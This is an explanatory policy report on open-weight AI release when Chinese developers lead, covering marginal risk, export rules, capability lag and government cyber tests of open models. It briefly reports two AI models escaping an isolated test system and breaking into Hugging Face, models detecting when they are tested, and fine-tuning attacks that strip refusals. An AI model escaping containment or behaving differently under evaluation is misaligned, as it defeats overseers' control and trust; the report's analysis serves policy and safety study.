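# Open-weight AI release policy when the strategic rival is the leading open releaser

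## What open-weight release is, and how Chinese developers came to lead it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, whose parameters stay on servers the developer controls while users send requests and receive answers. Since 2025 the most capable open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese companies, while the leading American laboratories have kept their best models closed and published weaker ones or none. This has changed the decision about whether to publish a model, both for the laboratories that make that decision and for the governments that try to influence it.

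### What a developer gives away

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the system predicts text well. The software that runs the model is fairly short, and much of it is already public. Nearly everything that was expensive to produce is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

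The file may still be hard to use. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, has 816 billion, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. People without such hardware can pay for access from hosting companies, which download the weights and run their own copies. This arrangement also helps developers that are short of hardware, such as Moonshot, which had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets such a company draw on computing capacity that others have paid for.

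A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. It can delete the files from its own page, but existing copies keep working without any connection to the developer, and anyone who has one can post it again. For example, in February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. If a fault such as a dangerous ability is discovered six months after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and the people who want the dangerous ability have the least reason to. With a closed model, the developer can change the system overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

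### Open weights, open source and licences

People often call these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of that term, requires detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the required data information. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The models that do qualify come largely from research groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. Nvidia has published much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron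 models.

An outsider who has only a model's weights can run the model and change it, but cannot find out what went into it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives this as a reason for organisations to be careful about adopting open-weight models.

Weights also come with a licence, a contract about their use. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese developers loosening their terms between 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The trend has since partly reversed. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open among the models that hosting businesses past a $20 million threshold may sell only under a separate agreement. Courts have tested few of these terms. A licence can restrain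 a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does very little to stop someone who intends to use the model for a crime.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers try to prevent misuse in two ways. The first is safety tuning, which trains a model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it. The second is system-level safeguards, which the developer runs around the model. These include filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans, and they are not part of the downloaded file. A hosting company may add its own filters, but a person running a private copy has none of these safeguards.

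This is why the developer of an open-weight model has to build so many safeguards into the weights before release, and why Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. How much that training helps depends on how well it withstands other people's changes to the model.

They do so mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and hospitals and law firms use it to adapt general models to their own work. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing requests or to acquire a dangerous skill, which researchers call a fine-tuning attack.

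Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which gives it some of the strong model's abilities. This requires only the answers, which closed models also give their customers, so others can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are secret.

### From Llama to Kimi

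Meta made open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023. At first it competed mostly with Mistral, a French start-up whose small models were the most widely adopted at the time. Llama 3 moved the lead to the United States in April 2024. Chinese laboratories were then largely followers. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many had begun by building on Llama.

Chinese developers' lead in open models became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in American stock market history. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the best open model from each region on Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On this measure, the best Chinese model had already passed the best American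 one in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3.

R1's success led other companies to start releasing open models. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's most vocal defenders of closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025. Alibaba published its Qwen3 family in April 2025, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-4.5. By early December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on an Arena leaderboard, according to a count by Meinhardt and colleagues. Newer versions followed through 2026, including GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

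American companies still publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google has its Gemma family, Nvidia has Nemotron, and the start-up Thinking Machines released a large model called Inkling in July 2026. But OpenAI and Google keep their most capable systems closed, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring public model at the start of December 2026, is also closed. Meta had turned to closed models before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats that release as a change of direction. The change was partial, because Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Amazon then released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

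Meanwhile, American organisations have begun borrowing from Chinese developers, reversing the earlier pattern. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), summarising a Hugging Face report, says that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. This count overstates the borrowing because it includes files that a chipmaker merely converted to run well on its own hardware. Still, few American organisations were training original open models of that size.

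### Three meanings of "leading"

China leads in open models by three measures. At the latest counts, its models score highest, people download them most, and developers build on them most. These leads differ a good deal in size and in how easily China could lose them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures on ability, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier, so the best Chinese and American open models were about three months apart. These figures count only public releases, and a laboratory may have had an equally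 good model in private for some time before.

The three-month lead is small and does not hold on every task. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on eight of twelve tests and Ergo on four. Three of those four were Amazon's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check. Still, one strong American release could plausibly reverse the order.

Downloads are harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on what one counts. Policy papers tend to quote Longpre and colleagues, from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, who found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had come out ahead. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% and international online groups 23.8%, and many of these compress or repackage other people's models rather than train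 their own from scratch. A repackaged Qwen model counts toward the share of whoever uploaded it. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. The tally also includes image and speech models, and excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

Lambert and Brand found a much wider gap when they counted downloads of only about 1,500 prominent language models, assigning each to the country where its developer has its headquarters. On that count, China passed the United States in late July 2025, and by March 2026 it had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads against 723 million. Their count is the better measure of whose language models people choose, while the 17% figure is the better measure of who takes part in open AI generally.

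Neither figure is good evidence about the most powerful models. Roughly three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models below 10 billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Automated testing inflates download counts, but they can also understate use, since a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to all its staff may count as a single download. Among the large models, the American ones do rather well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had exceptionally high early adoption for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had less than is normal for its size.

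A derivative is a new model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Making one takes some work, so derivatives are better evidence of commitment than downloads, though they show only what people choose to publish. The Chinese lead is largest on this measure. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Qwen accounts for almost all of the Chinese share. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, more than Google's and Meta's combined, and the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026).

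This lead would probably be the slowest to disappear, because developers who have built their tools and habits around one family of models tend to stay with it. The American families Llama and Gemma give some evidence of this, since each kept about a tenth of new derivatives through a year in which its maker released little. So the country with the strongest open model could change in a week while most of the world's adapted models were still based on Qwen. The leads also raise different worries. The most capable weights anyone can get matter most to someone afraid that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model, whereas derivatives matter more to a government worried about foreign influence over its software.

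When American companies had both the best closed models and the best open ones, an American laboratory could keep models as capable as its own from being openly released by withholding its weights, as long as the other American laboratories did the same. Now a Chinese company is likely to release the weights of a comparable model within months, and neither the laboratory nor the US government can stop it. What should a laboratory or a government consider when deciding whether a model's weights should be public, and how much of the older case for caution still holds?

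## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

The harm a release does depends partly on what else people can get. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model already has search engines, hacking tools, closed models and all publicly available model weights. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with those tools. Total risk is all the harm people do once the model is out, whatever tools they use.

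Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks of some kind a year with existing tools, and would carry out 103 if they could also download a certain model. With the release, the total risk is 103 attacks and the marginal risk is three. The police might find that criminals used the new model in 40 of the 103, but 37 of those would have happened anyway by other means. The marginal figure can mislead too, because three extra attacks may sound tolerable even when the first 100 were already too many to cope with.

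How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk in a world without language models as its baseline, estimates it from historical frequencies and expert judgement, and counts all the risk that language models add as marginal risk. A laboratory deciding about a single release usually makes a narrower comparison, with the best tools people already have, and this can make a model look harmless even if it looks dangerous compared with a world without language models.

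### A test in six steps

The most influential account of marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profit groups and companies, including some with an interest in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They borrowed from threat modelling, the way computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how, and proposed six steps for examining any one kind of misuse:

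1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already defends against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
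6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study can still be correct. It might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

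Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. The first was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, some of them free, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the fine-tuned model without special skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get around any guardrails. The marginal risk was already considerable and the defences were weak, although Kapoor and colleagues thought it was feasible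 to crack down on models tailored for this purpose.

The two cases show why a single verdict on "open models" is of little use and how quickly a verdict can become outdated. The low rating for finding software flaws rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its leading models had got out of an isolated test system and broken into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that AI can now carry out attacks of a kind for which there was little evidence in 2024. It is no direct evidence about open models, because the models involved were closed, but open models usually catch up with closed ones.

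Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the test as a complete rule for release decisions. The test leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding one, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also permits several baselines. Analysts can compare an open release with the status quo or with offering the same model only through a closed service. The second comparison requires checking how well the closed service's safeguards work.

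### What the US government concluded in 2024

The American government took up the idea within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models with public weights, and one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), did the work. After receiving 332 public comments, the NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

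NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class. It also had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models below ten billion parameters. Third, it had to come from future releases, over and above the weights already public. NTIA included this last condition because nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction mainly affects models that are still unreleased.

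NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them, and keep restrictions available in case the evidence changed. It wanted officials to measure, among other things, how long open models take to match new abilities in closed models. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", so the advice is not a general finding that open weights are safe.

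NTIA also recognized that its method might produce the evidence for withholding a model only after the model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. It partly addressed this by treating the best closed models as an early warning, since open models were likely to show similar abilities "within months or years". If a closed model turns out to be good at helping people make weapons, the government has roughly that long to prepare before open models are likely to match it.

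NTIA's 2024 report named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute and EleutherAI as examples of companies and groups that had published weights. None is Chinese, so an American restriction at the time would have reached most of the developers the agency had in mind. It would now miss the developers of the strongest open models.

The evidence on weapons is also less reassuring than it was in 2024. That year NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, described treating models as having crossed a danger threshold because the company could not rule out that they had. This is a precaution and does not prove that the models crossed the threshold.

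Measurement of marginal risk has improved less than hoped. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open weights over closed ones as still unclear. Testing has also become harder because the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

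### How a rival's release moves the baseline

A foreign competitor can quickly change only one of NTIA's three comparisons, the one with weights that are already public. For example, when Amazon recently published Ergo's weights, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for about four weeks. By this comparison, Ergo added risk only where it was better than Kimi at something dangerous. If Moonshot had kept Kimi closed, Ergo would have been the strongest open model yet, and its marginal risk would have been larger.

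The effect of timing is easier to see in a formula. This one is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the quantities in it with much precision:

**added harm = (harm rate with the new model − harm rate with the best model already open) × months until a rival open model matches it**

The term in brackets is the harm added each month because attackers have the new model. The number of months is how long that harm can be attributed to the release, which is until attackers would have had an equally good model from someone else.

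Suppose a closed model reaches some level of ability in January. An American laboratory two months behind the closed frontier reaches the same level in March and publishes its model's weights at once. Foreign open models trail the frontier by six months, so one would have reached that level in July. Attackers therefore get the ability four months early. If they cause ten incidents a month with the best model already open and would cause 13 with the new one, the release adds three incidents a month for four months, or 12 in all.

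Changing only the foreign lag gives these results:

| Lag of foreign open models behind the closed frontier | Early access for attackers | Added incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 12 |
| 7 months | 5 months | 15 |

The laboratory and its model are the same in every row, yet the release does two and a half times as much harm with a seven-month lag as with a four-month lag. With a lag of two months or less, it would add no harm. On the general index described earlier, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind in early December 2026, which is close to the top row. But the added harm depends on the lag in the particular dangerous skill. A foreign model could match an American one at writing essays and still be half a year behind it at finding software flaws.

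Even a short period of early access can do serious harm. For rare catastrophes, the harm rate is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss. If a release raised the monthly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point, four months of early access would cause 400 additional deaths on average. Most of the time no attack would occur, and the laboratory could easily conclude that it had been right to publish.

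The number of months in the formula is also a forecast, and forecasts about a foreign company can be badly wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival model arrives on schedule, four months after the American release, and a 20% chance that the rival stops publishing its best weights and nothing comparable appears for two years. The expected period of early access is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24, or eight months. The 20% chance of a policy change in Hangzhou or Beijing therefore doubles the added harm. Laboratories that justify a release by citing a competitor's next one should say how sure they are that it is coming.

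The same calculation applies to a Chinese laboratory, whose releases are compared with American open models. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so a Chinese company that releases a new leading model gives attackers roughly three months of access that no other open release would have given them. By this measure the leading developer adds the most harm, and at present that developer is usually Chinese. A country that makes no leading models of its own should care mostly about total risk, because its hospitals and banks have to defend themselves against whatever models are public, no matter who released them.

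The formula leaves out benefits. Defenders also get the new model early, and they may use the extra months to find and fix their own weaknesses. The formula also assumes that the American release does not affect when the rival's model appears, and the main objection to marginal risk concerns that assumption.

### Baselines written into rules

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a moving baseline into law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. It also contained what *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes as the first export controls on AI models. Companies would need permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The controls applied to models trained with at least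 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the very largest.

The US AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights from its licence requirement because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks. The rule's security guidelines for data centres also did not apply to "intentional publication" of weights, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

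According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its training had passed the threshold. This exemption applied marginal-risk reasoning, and it made some sense, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it also gave foreign developers some influence over American export controls. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model stronger than a controlled American one, the American model would no longer be controlled.

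The rule never took full effect. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that the bureau began rescinding it on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, and promised a replacement without giving a date. So there is no record of how the comparison would have worked. Officials would have had to decide which open model was the most powerful, which can depend on the test used.

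The Trump administration's voluntary review of advanced models before release, which followed an executive order of June 2026, also excludes open-weight models. Officials told companies in August that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption may reflect a wish for more American open models after Chinese ones drew attention.

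Marginal risk gives little support to a blanket exemption like this one. It could justify a light review for an open model that is weaker than several others already public, but the test is meant to catch an open model that is stronger than all of them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for including open-weight models because the ordinary use of any model carries foreseeable risks, which developers should reduce to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. That argument is based on total risk, so it would hold even if every open model had a close substitute.

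Companies have also written the idea into their own rules. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards at each level. In April 2025 the company added a provision that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

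OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Even without this provision, the company's safety advisers consider other developers' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

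Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The conditions address some of the obvious worries, since OpenAI could not quietly relax its rules on the basis of a rumour. But the promise to stay more protective than the competitor is weaker than it sounds when the competitor has published its weights, because almost any closed service is more protective than a private copy of an open model. The main constraint on OpenAI would be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

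The clause is harder to apply to a decision to publish weights. The framework treats such a release as a significant change that can require a new assessment. It also calls for testing that includes fine-tuning, because attackers could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI followed this approach before releasing gpt-oss, training versions of the model for dangerous skills and comparing them with other open models.

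The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to keep using and developing it. The newer framework also contains a different kind of baseline, one that a competitor's release cannot change. A model reaches the middle of the framework's three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT and before any capable open chatbot.

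### Many small additions

OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline avoids the main objection to marginal risk, which is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. A developer can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the best one already open and truthfully say that it adds very little risk. The next developer can do the same from the higher baseline. After enough rounds, the public has a model that no one would have agreed to release at the start, even though no single release added much risk.

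Suppose an American and a Chinese developer take turns releasing models, with one released every two months for two years. Each model is slightly more capable than the last and raises harm by one incident a month. Using the formula above, each developer estimates that its release adds two incidents, because the other developer will match or pass it in two months. The estimates for all 12 releases total 24 incidents.

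The first release raises the rate by one incident a month, the second brings the increase to two, and by the last two months of the second year the increase is 12. This adds up to 156 extra incidents over the two years, far more than the 24 the developers counted between them.

Both developers' arithmetic is correct. If the American company alone had withheld all six of its models, there would have been only 12 fewer incidents, as the formula gives for six releases. The same is true if the Chinese company alone had withheld its models. But if both had withheld, there would have been 156 fewer. The formula correctly measures what one developer can achieve alone, but leaves out almost everything the two could achieve together. A government that looks only at marginal risk will therefore tend to undervalue an agreement with its rival, because each side's own restraint looks nearly worthless.

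The formula can also be wrong about one developer acting alone. The example assumes that the Chinese company would have kept to its schedule whatever the American one did, but developers build on each other's published models, as Chinese laboratories did with Llama. If withholding a model would have delayed the rival's next one by six months, the calculation should count those six months as an effect of the release.

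One response is to give up the moving baseline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing open weights in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context rather than ideology or precedent. Under such a scheme, the tenth small step would face the same standard as the first. But a fixed standard might stop a university from publishing a model weaker than one with ten million downloads, even though blocking it would not hinder any attacker.

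It is better to keep both baselines and use them for different questions. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, shows how dangerous publicly available models have become, and so how much a society should spend on defending itself. A moving baseline shows whether withholding a particular model would make things any better. When the available models are very dangerous and withholding one more would hardly help, it makes sense to spend on defences and negotiate with the other developers. It would be a mistake to conclude that the situation is safe. NTIA warned against this in 2024, when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

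Governments could also require developers to keep a running total of the incidents that successive releases add. A rule that permits any release adding fewer than three incidents would have allowed all 12 models in the example, while a limit on the combined increase since a fixed date would have stopped the sequence at some point, at least for the developers it covered. The American and Chinese governments would both need to adopt the limit, because one that bound only American companies would not cover the Chinese half of the sequence.

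Either approach depends on measurements that developers seldom make. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends basing the scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. Any open model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuing monitoring. The framework also warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because other people keep modifying the model. DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning made misuse more practical wherever users could get past its safeguards, and later fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards further. A model that added little risk in its first week may add more after others have modified it for six months, and the developer can then do little about it because the weights are already public.

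## How far Chinese open models trail the closed frontier, and what misuse has followed

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers measure it by giving an open model a set of tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. If an open model released in June matches a closed model released that February, the lag is four months. The harm added by releasing an open model depends partly on the lag.

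Governments watch the lag closely in computer security, where defenders can use the time. While only closed models are very good at finding software flaws, their developers can give them to trusted defenders to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Once an open model is as capable, anyone can use it to find flaws in systems that nobody has repaired. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the lag "preparation time".

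Only part of the lag is useful to defenders. Suppose a bank gets access to the closed model after two months and takes another three to find and repair the flaws in its own systems. If the lag is six months, the bank finishes a month before a comparable open model arrives, but if the lag falls to four, it finishes a month too late.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities out of the wrong hands.

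### What government testers found in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the British institute AISI gave its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each on one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

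At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute calls "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The two tests together gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

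The institute puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro 28 cents. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help when a model sometimes succeeds, but not when the attack requires a step it can never do.

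AISI gives several reasons for caution. Its simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. The lag also measures only past progress. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the July result gave no indication of when an open model would match them.

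The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several security tests into one scale and also placed the model level with Opus 4.6, four months behind. GLM-5.2 was nearer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, where it was closer to GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

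A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the frontier has just advanced sharply. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack they can, with partial credit for intermediate steps. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, though their releases were only about two months apart. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks used to test its safeguards.

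UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed the next model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, lets an attacker run any program on the target.

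Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, a result these averages don't show. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. If Kimi's true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried ten such networks would have about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and at a real company the failed attempts might alert somebody. Even so, a model that usually fails can be useful to a criminal who can choose among thousands of poorly defended companies.

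### GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying weights.

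The new ability came from fine-tuning alone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, rewarding it for solving tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. The model's skill at building attacks rose even more than its skill at finding flaws, though Z.ai apparently had not planned this.

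Most of the ExploitBench scores below are Z.ai's own. The exception is the score for Mythos Preview, which is from CAISI.

| Model | Weights | Announced | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | By August 2026 | 78% |

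The best open score more than doubled in two months. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than every closed model the company tested on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. If those figures are right, GLM-5.3 had caught up with closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind the newest ones at exploiting them.

Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over a thousand of them serious, and wrote that the world needed "an open shield". This argument has some merit outside the United States. A closed model's head start helps only the defenders its developer trusts with access, and a hospital in a country the developer has never dealt with may get its first useful tool when someone releases an open-weight model.

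But the delay lasted only two weeks, which gave organisations very little time to repair the flaws Z.ai's partners had found. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The weights were public by early September, and on 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

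Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own analysis comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April but kept from general release. It had instead given Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was over.

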